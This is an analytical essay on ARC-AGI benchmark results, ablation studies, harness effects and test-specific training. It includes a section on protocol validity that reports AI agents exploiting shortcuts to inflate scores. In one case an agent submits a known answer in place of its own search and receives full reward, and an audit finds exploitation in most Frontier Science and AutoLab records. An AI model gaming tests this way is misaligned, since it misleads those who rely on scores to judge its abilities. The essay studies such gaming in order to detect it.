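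The later models continued in the same direction. Opus 5 wrote equations for the reflections in July, and by September ARC Prize found Astra tracking objects, rules and plans in a dense algebraic shorthand of its own. Someone who followed only the replays would have seen each model turn observations into compact rules better than the last.

Another early sign was how well models did with more help. In July, Zeng and colleagues reported that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99% on the public games in a harness that made them write each game's rules as a program. Much as in Snell and colleagues' experiments, help brought out an ability that barely showed on the plain test, and later models then showed much of it without that help.

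### The 2011 prediction against the record

On a chart, the 2026 scores look much like Goertzel's forecast of very poor results, a large jump and then steadier progress. The replays also give him some support, because the May models had several of the abilities they needed and still scored close to zero.

The intermediate scores fit Christiano's view better. If everything depended on reaching a critical level, few models should score between failure and success, but the record passed through 1.5%, 7.8% and 30.2% before reaching 62.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored in between, at 49.8%. It would be surprising for three companies to complete a delicate combination of parts within months of one another, unless they had copied the same missing piece. Gradual gains from similar training methods would explain the timing more easily, as would a rush to train on similar games after ARC Prize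 published the format.

Goertzel's forecast concerned adding parts to an integrated architecture, and the public record doesn't show whether anyone added one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain. A developer could investigate by saving copies of one model at successive stages of training and testing each on the same hidden games. If the copies failed nearly every game until some point and then succeeded at most of them, that would favour a critical level. If they mastered the games a few at a time, that would favour Christiano's account, and the number of levels completed would have been a useful measure of progress from the start.

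## Which part of a combined system earns its score

Goertzel and Wigmore expected an integrated system to do badly until its parts worked together. If such a system does well, its score will reflect everything used to produce it, including the training data, the computing power and the software around the model. Any of these could account for most of the score, though the developers will naturally credit the design.

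The problem is older than language models. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), the AI pioneer Allen Newell complained that psychologists were studying one small phenomenon at a time and that their findings weren't adding up to an account of the mind. He proposed, among other remedies, building a single program that performs many tasks, such as all the parts of a standard intelligence test. With John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, he later developed Soar, a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support every kind of mental task. Developers add knowledge for particular tasks.

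Testing the whole program can show that the parts work together, but it doesn't separate the architecture's contribution from that of the knowledge. Laird and three colleagues published a paper in 2009 on the challenges of evaluating human-level systems, and Soar's history illustrates this one. In 1997, TacAir-Soar flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise, using more than 5,000 hand-written rules. Soar may be a good architecture, or rules that good might produce a competent pilot in several architectures. To find out, someone would have to give a rival architecture the same knowledge. Performance in a simulated air mission also can't be measured on the same scale as a puzzle score, so it can't rank Soar against a language model. Goertzel's Hyperon is even harder to judge from a total score, because its parts are meant to improve one another.

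Researchers usually deal with this by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part and measuring how much the score changes.

### A brain-inspired design and its simpler successors

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) shows how much an ablation can change the interpretation of a good score. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a design inspired by how different brain regions work at different speeds. HRM has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast module for details. The fast module updates its state several times, the slow module then updates once, and the fast module starts again from the new plan. After each pass, HRM can feed its internal state back in and refine its answer, for up to 16 rounds.

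HRM has only 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 puzzles, with no text. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of the 34.5% that Wang and colleagues list for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. They called HRM a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems".

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested the claim in August 2025. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered the first score impressive for such a small model. Konstantin Schürholt of the AI company Ndea then led ablations on the public puzzles.

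| Change to HRM or its training | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | Rises by 13 points |
| Train only on the target puzzles' examples, without 560 other puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Use 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

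Schürholt compared HRM with a transformer, the standard network design behind language models. He matched the number of parameters, but HRM used more computing per puzzle. He also didn't tune the transformer's settings. Both differences favoured HRM, so the hierarchy itself may add less than five points to the score.

The refinement rounds mattered far more, mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both used a single round at test time. Researchers at MIT's Poggio Lab reached a similar conclusion on Sudoku, where a flat network of the same total capacity did about as well as HRM.

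Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung then removed the hierarchy altogether in *Less is More* (2025), which introduces the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Jolicoeur-Martineau complains that it was hard to tell which parts of HRM helped because the HRM paper had no ablation table. TRM has one two-layer network that alternates between revising its working notes and its answer. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A 5-million-parameter version solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM.

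The Sudoku ablations put HRM's features back into TRM one at a time. Using two separate networks, as the hierarchy requires, lowered the score by 5 points. HRM also used a shortcut in training. A network learns by tracing its errors back through the steps that produced them, and HRM traced them through only the last two of six steps to save memory. Restoring this shortcut lowered the score by 31 points. The feature with the largest effect was therefore a detail of the training procedure, with little connection to the brain.

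*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) later broke down TRM's own score in the same way and found that 10.75 points came from generating 1,000 answers to each puzzle and taking a vote. Accuracy fell to zero when the model received a blank or random label in place of the puzzle's usual one. HRM also depends on the label. Neither model sees a puzzle's worked examples when it answers, so it has to learn the rule beforehand by training on those examples under the puzzle's label.

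Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* gets almost the same score with a small transformer that took an hour and a half to train on one consumer graphics card. It too learns a separate label for each puzzle and trains on the test puzzles' examples. Three different architectures with a similar training recipe all scored between 40% and 45%, so the recipe explains the scores better than any of the architectures does. A score of 40% is about as likely without a brain-like hierarchy as with one, so it is hardly evidence that the hierarchy leads to general reasoning.

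### How an ablation can mislead

*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by querying a database. One of its tools translates ordinary language into database queries. Removing the tool barely hurt the agent's performance on a standard set of questions, but hurt it badly when the database's tables and columns had meaningless names. A developer who saw only the second result would conclude that the agent needs the tool.

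The tool's translations contributed nothing and sometimes did harm. But the tool also showed the agent how the database was organised, which the agent needed to know when the names were meaningless. You can discover this by running a third version that replaces the tool with a plain description of the database. Removing a part shows how much the system depends on it in one setting, and replacing it with a well-chosen substitute can also show why.

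The same caution applies to cognitive architectures. If removing Hyperon's logical reasoning lowered its score, the reasoning itself might be useful, or the rest of the system might only be missing facts it normally gets through the reasoner. Supplying those facts directly would help distinguish these explanations.

Developers also add parts that don't help. In the first round of ARC Prize's 2026 milestone contest, the third-place entry, forge, could generate several candidate moves, score them and choose among them. Its best run had all of these features switched off, though a casual reader of its design could easily have credited them for its rank. Tufa Labs, which came first, reported that hand-crafted tools hurt its model. It credited most of its gains to better base models and the ability to view the board as an image.

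### One model, several harnesses

The harness experiments on ARC-AGI-3 are a kind of ablation too, because the model's weights stay the same while the software around it changes.

When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, OpenAI examined what information the model retained between moves. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only past moves and short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 frames. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before. Because OpenAI changed both settings at once, the 25-point gain doesn't show which change contributed more.

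The "provider adapter" uses the same two features, and it raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on the hidden games from 62.7% to 99.9%. ARC Prize found that the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and cost less at every level of reasoning. Extra computing therefore can't explain the improvement. According to Faisal, the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter, 30 points more than in the Standard harness.

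| Model | Games | Plainer harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 hidden games | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | variant of public game TR87 | 0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | public game BP35 | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows come from a different kind of harness. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested these on the full public set. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the Opus 4.6 results to argue that hand-crafted harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, much less to new fields. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is one of the three games it names, so the harness may have carried over to one new game and not the other, which would make transfer unreliable but not absent.

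In an extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so the model contributes nothing to the score.

Some harness comparisons also differ in more than the harness. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%, and credited the system's design. ARC Prize's 30.2% score for Opus 5 comes from the hidden games, which are harder than the public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public games with no special help. If AVO played the public games, part of the 70-point gap comes from the easier games.

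GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Zeng and colleagues' rule-writing harness. The researchers reran every game that scored below 80, this time with more reasoning, and kept the better result. Choosing the better of two scores raises the average even if the harness doesn't help. For example, a model that wins a game half the time will win at least one of two independent attempts 75% of the time.

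### Which condition measures progress

The Standard harness keeps the comparison between companies equal. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game, but the model must decide what to write down for later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. At launch, ARC Prize was stricter and kept all harnesses designed for the games off the official leaderboard, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who had prepared it for the test.

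OpenAI replied that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A test that deletes the reasoning measures the models under conditions that OpenAI's customers rarely encounter. OpenAI also found it implausible that 2D puzzles were unusually difficult for a model that had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

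The comparison with people supports OpenAI on this point. Human players remember why they made their previous moves, and ARC Prize never asked its testers to play without that memory. But people also played without a code interpreter or a scratch pad. ARC Prize notes this difference when discussing a more elaborate harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra wrote software for each game. In one maze game, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize therefore treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

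When judging progress toward general AI, what matters most about a harness is how much of the solution it supplies. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses them for every kind of work. An instruction to write the rules as a program supplies a method that a person worked out with these games in mind. A recording of human moves supplies the complete answer. By Chollet's definition, supplying more of the solution adds to the system's priors, which makes the same score weaker evidence of general intelligence.

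On that basis, Astra's 99.9% is the better estimate of what the whole system can learn, while its 62.7% is more useful for comparing it with other companies' models under identical conditions. OpenAI's experiment also showed that GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% was poor evidence that the model couldn't learn the games, because it lost its earlier reasoning on every move. ARC Prize now reports scores under both conditions.

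The foundation also expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside models. Chain-of-thought prompting began with users asking models to write out their reasoning, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason without being asked. A harness that works across many fields may therefore be an early sign of what later models will do without one.

### Why the credit can't always be divided

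Astra's score is hard to divide into 62.7 points from the model and the rest from the adapter, as ARC Prize's results at two levels of reasoning show.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched off | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Maximum reasoning adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the adapter. The adapter adds 61.5 points without reasoning and 35.9 with it. Averaging over the two orders in which they can be added would credit reasoning with 14.7 points and the adapter with 48.7, but this split is only an accounting convention.

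Part of the difference comes from the scale, since a score of 96.7% leaves little room for improvement. The gains are much closer when measured in odds. Maximum reasoning multiplies Astra's odds of success by about 3.1 in the Standard harness and 2.4 with the adapter.

In the top row, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. If the model really produced no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to retain, and the gain would have to come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Testing each feature separately would show which one was responsible.

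### Whether parts add or multiply

Cognitive synergy predicts a particular pattern in ablations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has two parts that fail independently, and that each does its job 90% of the time, or 30% if weakened.

| How the parts combine | Both good | One weakened | Both weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed | 81% | 27% | 9% |
| Either one is enough | 99% | 93% | 51% |

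When both parts must succeed, weakening one already causes most of the loss. The two single losses add up to 108 points, while weakening both parts together lowers the score by 72. When either part is enough, the single losses add up to only 12 points, but weakening both lowers the score by 48. Comparing single and joint removals can therefore show whether the system requires both parts or only one of them.

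*EviRepair* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for repairing security flaws, includes such a comparison. The full system resolves 73.04% of its cases. Replacing the team of agents that diagnoses the flaw with a single agent lowers that rate by 3.91 points, and doing the same to the team that writes the repair lowers it by 5.21. Replacing both lowers it by 12.17 points, more than the sum of the two separate losses, 9.12. *EviRepair* concludes that the stages "reinforce each other" because each can catch errors the other misses. That is valuable, but it means the stages act as backups for each other, which is nearly the opposite of working only in combination.

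TRM's Sudoku results look more like synergy. Jolicoeur-Martineau undid seven of the changes that separate TRM from HRM, one at a time, and the losses add up to 79 points. Yet HRM, which has none of the seven, scores only 32.4 points lower than TRM. When only HRM's training shortcut was restored, TRM kept the other six changes but scored 56.5%, barely more than HRM's 55.0%. Those six added almost nothing without the seventh, much as Goertzel and Wigmore would expect. The seventh was exceptional, though, because TRM still scored at least 73.7% with any one of the others missing. Adding parts can also lower the score. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a TRM variant with extra internal states fell to 77.6%.

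In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined their own program, AlexNot, with NVARC, another complete program. AlexNot solves grid puzzles without a neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, using built-in pattern detectors to guide the search, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. NVARC, a neural system, won the 2025 contest with about 24%. Together they scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

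If the two programs' successes were independent and the pair got credit whenever either was right, the pair would score about 34%. If NVARC could already solve everything AlexNot could, the pair would score 24%, the same as NVARC alone. The combined system's actual score is closer to 34%, which suggests that the programs solve largely different puzzles. This calculation is rough because the three scores come from different sets of puzzles. Computing power is unlikely to explain the gain, because AlexNot gets through all 240 hidden contest puzzles in under five minutes.

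Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. That seems right about the score, but each program can work alone and cover the other's failures, whereas in Goertzel's design memory and reasoning are supposed to help each other during a task. ARC Prize describes NVARC, the neural half of the pair, as an ensemble of a language model that trains during the test and components based on TRM, so even that half's success has no single source.

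*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contests' public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents test guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which they can still read after their context window fills up. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary choices in design, inference and training rather than to any single component.

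This list mixes at least two kinds of part. The system uses a language model with 176 billion parameters, which at the usual 16 bits each would need 352 gigabytes, several times the memory of the single graphics card available for the games. Frieder prunes the model and stores much of it at three bits per parameter. The model could hardly run without this compression, so removing the compression would presumably destroy the score. But this would show only that an agent needs a working model, not how the agent learns. Removing the saved files would test the design better, and removing both the files and the trained weights would show whether one makes up for the other.

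### Comparisons that would make a partial result informative

A fair test of an integrated system compares it with a plain model that has the same budget for training, attempts and time and is tuned as carefully. HRM's comparison with a transformer matched neither the budget nor the tuning, and TRM's vote over 1,000 answers shows how easily gains from repeated attempts can be mistaken for gains from better architecture.

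Testing a system by removing its parts gets expensive. A design with ten components needs 56 runs: one with the whole system, ten with one part missing and 45 with two parts missing. At $18,817 each, the cost of Astra's best run, they would cost slightly over $1 million, not counting repeat runs to check for luck. Developers could start with the links that matter most in their theory, and replace each part with a simple substitute that removes its function but keeps its information.

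The tasks should be ones that nobody had seen when the developers fixed the design. Forge's developer found that checks on public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score, and a harness built around known games can succeed for reasons that apply only to those games. Running the unchanged system on tasks from an unrelated field would also help.

An integrated system could lose to specialised programs on every task and still do well in a test of whether its parts cooperate. Suppose an unfinished system scores 10%, where a specialised program scores 30%. If a plain model with the same computing power also scores 10%, the architecture has added nothing to the score so far. Suppose instead that the plain model scores 3%, and the system falls to 3% when its planner can no longer use its memory. If that pattern has a probability of 0.6 when the parts help each other as the designers intended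 and 0.1 when they don't, an observer who initially gave cooperation a 25% probability should raise that to 67%. This probability applies only to cooperation between the existing parts. The finished design might still not produce general intelligence, and parts that cooperate on small tasks might fail to do so on large ones.

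## Whether specialised systems and test-specific training can pass for general ability

Goertzel and Wigmore expected that, for every task, some specialised program would outperform an unfinished general system. For most of AI's history this was usually true, most famously in board games. On ARC Prize's grid puzzles, however, general models overtook specialised systems within about a year, which raises the question of how much those models had been trained for the test.

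### Chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing an early chess program, suggested that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual effort. That was a reasonable guess when the only good chess players were people. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules its developers had tuned for chess. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had trained on human games and then by playing against itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, but it couldn't play any other game.

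ARC Prize designed its first puzzles to resist what *ARC-AGI-3* calls "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts". The paper gives Go as an example of a task where such shortcuts had worked. AlphaGo did more than memorize, since it played well in positions that had never come up before. But all those positions belonged to one game with fixed rules, which AlphaGo could practise as often as its developers wanted.

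Deep Blue's specialised search has little to do with today's general models, whereas developers now use AlphaGo's method of learning by trial and reward to teach language models to reason. Nobody could have inferred this difference from the match results, since both systems had beaten a champion.

### How general models overtook the specialists on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize's yearly contest favours small, specialised systems. Entries to the ARC-AGI-2 track run without internet access on four modest graphics cards and have twelve hours to attempt 240 hidden puzzles. The 2025 winner, NVIDIA's NVARC, scored 24.03%.

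*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how specialised NVARC is. Its developers took a general language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. They also cut its vocabulary to 16 symbols for the ten colours, a line break and a few markers, so it can no longer write English.

NVARC also trains during the test. For each puzzle, it makes 128 altered copies of the worked examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them, and trains a small add-on network on these copies. It then uses 16 altered views of the test grid to find likely answers and submits the two with the most support, since the rules allow two attempts.

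NVIDIA announced that its small model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones. The model had lost that lead by the time ARC Prize (2025) published the contest results. ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and the start-up Poetiq's system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 54%. NVARC was still much cheaper, at $0.20 a puzzle compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5 and about $30 for Poetiq's system.

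General models passed 90% the following summer. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. The contest entries improved almost as much. Faisal reports that four teams exceeded 85% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, had the highest score at 91.25%.

These scores come from different sets of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* says that the foundation keeps 120 "private" puzzles for the final contest ranking and another 120 "semi-private" ones for the leaderboard that entrants see during the contest. The foundation also tests commercial models on the semi-private puzzles, which requires sending those puzzles to the companies' servers and creates some risk of a leak.

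| System | Starting point | Puzzles | Contest limits? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 winner | Small language model retrained for the puzzles | Private | Yes | 24.03% |
| 76-million-parameter entry, 2026 | Trained from scratch | Semi-private | Yes | 35.69% |
| Nguyen and Trinh's best run, 2026 | General open model | Semi-private | Yes | 56.67% |
| Frieder's entry, 2026 | The same general open model | Semi-private | Yes | 87.22% |
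| Fields Model, 2026 winner | Not reported | Private | Yes | 91.25% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | General commercial model | Semi-private | No | 95.8% |

The scores in the last two rows are too close to show which system is better at the puzzles. They differ by 4.6 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about six points either way if we treat each of the 120 puzzles as right or wrong. Fields Model also had to work within the contest's limits, while GPT-6.2 did not.

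### What the 2026 winner does to the premise

If Chen trained Fields Model from scratch for these puzzles, its score is good evidence for Goertzel and Wigmore's premise, because a specialist roughly matched the best general model with far less computing power. If Chen adapted a general model, the score mainly shows that a general model can run with little computing power. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports which it was, but Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source, so anyone can check.

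The other 2026 entries make the second possibility more likely. The model trained from scratch beat the previous year's winning score but stayed below 36%. Frieder scored 87.22% with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general reasoning model, running inside Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool. Separate agents wrote and tested a program for each puzzle, and another agent then inspected the solutions and revised the answers.

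Nguyen and Trinh offer a fairer comparison, because they ran specialised and general models on the same hardware and the same 120 semi-private puzzles. At first, the specialised model NVARC was slightly ahead, with an average of 28.96% against 26.81% for the general model Qwen3.8-27B. With further training and better scheduling, they raised NVARC's average to 33.06%, but they raised Qwen3.8-27B to 44.03% and got 56.67% from the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

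Most of the improvement in Qwen3.8-27B came from using its time better. For instance, Nguyen and Trinh had the model make one long attempt at every puzzle before it tried any a second time. ARC Prize had already measured the unmodified model at 42.4% with no time limit, so most of the test-specific engineering helped the model use an ability it already had within twelve hours.

The premise therefore looks false for ARC-AGI-2 when judged on accuracy alone, but more plausible when cost also counts. Case and Danger report that their symbolic program, AlexNot, costs $0.000035 a puzzle, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost. AlexNot scores 13.33% on the public puzzles, far below the leading models. But its budget would pay for very little reasoning by a large language model, so a simple specialised program may still do better when the budget is very small.

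Goertzel and Wigmore could also reply that the general models were in effect specialised, because their developers had trained them for this kind of puzzle. This reply is partly right. Training a general model for a test doesn't make it less general, but it does make its score weaker evidence that it could do as well on unfamiliar tasks.

### How a general model becomes specialised for a test

The simplest way for test-specific training to pass for general ability is for test questions to leak into the training data. Keeping the answers secret helps, but a company that receives ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles could in principle store them, work out the answers and train on them. ARC Prize has not reported that any company did this.

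A developer can also specialise a model for a test without seeing the hidden questions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the hidden ones contain little that is new to the model. It then has much less to work out during the test, which is meant to measure how well it can solve unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize believes this has happened with its first two benchmarks, either deliberately or as a side effect of other training.

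Generating more puzzles doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh built 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules and checked that simple shortcuts couldn't solve them. A version of NVARC trained on all of these and real puzzles scored 28.61%, about the same as the original. Training on the real puzzles alone raised the average to 31.72%.

The likely reason is that the synthetic puzzles weren't similar enough to the real ones. The answer grid has the same shape as the input in about 70% of the public evaluation puzzles, but in only 10% of the synthetic ones. Every synthetic input also has exactly six colours and a strip along the edge that serves as a colour key. In addition, NVARC had already trained on millions of samples, so training on more may have added little. The result suggests that ARC Prize should worry more about how closely a developer's puzzles resemble the hidden ones than about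 how many the developer generates.

Developers can also tune a system on the public questions until it does much better on those than on new ones. In December 2025, Poetiq reported 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq noted that many language models do significantly worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones. The Decoder calls contamination the likely cause, though the same drop would occur if the semi-private puzzles were harder.

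When an observer objected that Poetiq's method was specific to these puzzles, the company replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was designed for general use. Under Chollet's distinction between a process and its product, a system that could build good solvers for many unrelated tests would be evidence of general ability, even if each solver worked on only one. Poetiq's score on one benchmark doesn't show that its system can do this.

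Selective reporting makes a system look better without changing it. Nguyen and Trinh found that repeated runs of the same NVARC setup varied with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Their best setup averaged 33.06% over five runs, but the best single run scored 34.86%. The more runs a team makes, the higher its best score is likely to be by luck alone. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs across many setups. If someone ran one setup that many times and published only the top score, it would be about five points above the true average, assuming the variation follows a bell curve. Using a separate private set for the final ranking removes most of this advantage, because luck on one set of puzzles doesn't carry over to another.

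### Gemini 3 and the colour code

ARC Prize's best-known evidence of test-specific knowledge comes from its check of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. People see the puzzles as coloured squares, but ARC Prize sends them to language models as grids of digits. Its instructions don't name the benchmark or give the colour each digit stands for. Yet the model's reasoning contained the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC Prize's colours. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so the model must have recognised the format from its training data.

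This is strong evidence that Gemini 3's training data included material about these puzzles, but not that it included any of the hidden ones. The public puzzles use the same colours, and researchers have been writing code and papers about them since 2019. The fact that 3 means green wouldn't help much in working out a new rule. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate and isn't sure how much it raised the score.

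Testers could measure the effect by giving a model the same hidden puzzles with the digits shuffled, or with letters in place of digits, so that the rules stayed the same but the format looked unfamiliar. A large drop in the score would mean that part of the original score depended on practice with the usual format, while little change would mean that familiarity with the format mattered little. The experiment wouldn't detect practice on the rules themselves, which would help in any format.

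### When a score counts as evidence of an ability

Agents can also find shortcuts during a test, because they can search the web, open files and run code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard called protocol validity. A score supports a claim about an ability only if the agent needed that ability to earn it. The protocol is everything that connects the task to the score, including what the agent can see, what it can change and how the grader works. In a software-repair test, for example, the agent is supposed to read the project's files. If one of those files contains the official fix, the agent can pass without knowing how to repair software.

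To show that a score is misleading, Shao and colleagues look for three things in the record of a run:

- **Exposure.** The protocol made a shortcut available.
- **Use.** The agent took it.
- **Credit.** The grader rewarded the result.

If an agent opens a hidden answer file but its submission doesn't depend on the contents, its score is still valid. If it copies leaked answers but gets no marks for them, the score isn't inflated. A faulty grader can also give marks for an empty file, which makes the score misleading even though the agent used no clever trick.

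One case comes from the "discover_sorting" task in the AutoLab benchmark, where the agent has to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The task description pointed to a published optimal design with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that design, with no recorded search of its own, and received the full reward of 1.0. The result is evidence that the agent can reproduce a known answer, but not that it can discover a new one.

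Shao and colleagues measure the size of the distortion by subtracting one score from another:

inflation = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

In an audit of 2,385 records from 15 agent benchmarks, 67.0% of the Frontier Science records showed a shortcut and an agent exploiting it, as did 66.7% of AutoLab's tasks. Where scores with and without the shortcut could be compared, the shortcut inflated them by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. An inflation of 1.00 means that the agent got full marks with the shortcut and none without it.

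These figures come from cases where the auditors had found a shortcut and had a second score for comparison, so they don't show that agent benchmarks in general overstate scores by at least 45 points. A language model makes the first judgment about each suspicious event. Shao and colleagues then check that the evidence it cites exists in the records, which catches invented evidence more reliably than it catches poor interpretation.

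The audit also can't detect most of what happens before the test. A model trained on a million similar puzzles can solve a new one through valid reasoning and leave nothing suspicious in the record. Auditors need other evidence to detect this kind of training, such as Gemini 3's colour code or a drop in scores on unfamiliar versions of the task.

Taken literally, the standard is also very demanding, because Chollet argued that enough data or built-in knowledge can replace almost any ability on a known task. A more practical question is which scores have been reached by systems that lack the ability. NVARC, a system that can't write a sentence, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, so a score in the twenties is poor evidence of general ability. A score above 90% is better evidence as long as every system known to have reached it started from a general model. It will lose that advantage if Fields Model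 turns out to be a pure specialist.

### Hidden, fresh and unfamiliar tasks

Each way of specialising needs a different remedy. Hidden questions prevent a developer from preparing for particular items if nobody outside the testing organisation sees them. ARC Prize's private puzzles meet that condition only because contest entries run offline on the organisers' machines, so a company that won't hand over its model can't take that test. As Nguyen and Trinh explain, each contest run covers both the private and semi-private puzzles, so testers can still compare Fields Model and GPT-6.2 on the semi-private set, which carries some risk of leaking. Comparing them on the private set would require either exposing it or persuading OpenAI to run its model on someone else's hardware. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions.

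Questions written after a model has finished training rule out leaks even when the model runs on its developer's servers. Shao and colleagues mention LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which replace their questions over time. But if new questions follow the old pattern, a model trained on a million near-copies of the old ones is just as well prepared for the new ones.

Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare over time, a problem forecasters already face when testers revise a benchmark. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones. The new set may be harder, or the model may have specialised in the old one. If people score 80% on the old set and 75% on the new one, added difficulty explains roughly five points of the model's drop, and the other 15 may come from specialisation. Testing people on every new set is expensive. Testing an older model that can't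 have trained on either set is cheaper, but a set that is harder for an old model isn't necessarily harder for a new one.

ARC Prize goes further in *ARC-AGI-3*, arguing that designers must make hidden tasks differ in kind from every public example, so that generating near-copies of the public tasks won't cover the hidden ones. Its results suggest how much difference an unfamiliar test can make.

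| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, are about two points apart on the puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. One explanation is that some developers trained their models heavily on grid puzzles while others built a broader ability. Another is that the games require skills the puzzles don't, such as exploring and remembering what happened many moves earlier, and Inkling lacks them. The results may also come from different harnesses, which can change a score by tens of points. The table shows that a high ARC-AGI-2 score doesn't guarantee the ability to learn an unfamiliar game, but it can't show which developers trained for the test.

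Switching to unfamiliar tasks makes it almost impossible to compare results over time. ARC-AGI-3, for example, shares neither its format nor its scoring with ARC-AGI-2. The tasks also become less novel after release, since any developer could start generating similar games once ARC Prize had published 25 of them. A high score in the first week would therefore have been stronger evidence of general learning than the same score six months later, even on games that were still hidden.

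Testers could use a stable hidden set to track changes over the years, along with a small set in a new format for each generation of models. The new set would be used only once, to check whether those changes still reflected a broader ability. If scores kept rising on the stable set but not on the new formats, specialisation would be the likelier explanation. Someone would have to keep inventing formats that are about equally hard for people.

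## Whether high scores carry over to other tasks and to real work

A model can earn a high score on hidden, unfamiliar questions without taking any shortcut and still be bad at everything else. To check whether high scores carry over, researchers can compare many models on many tests and see whether the same models do well on all of them. They can also give the models real work and grade the results.

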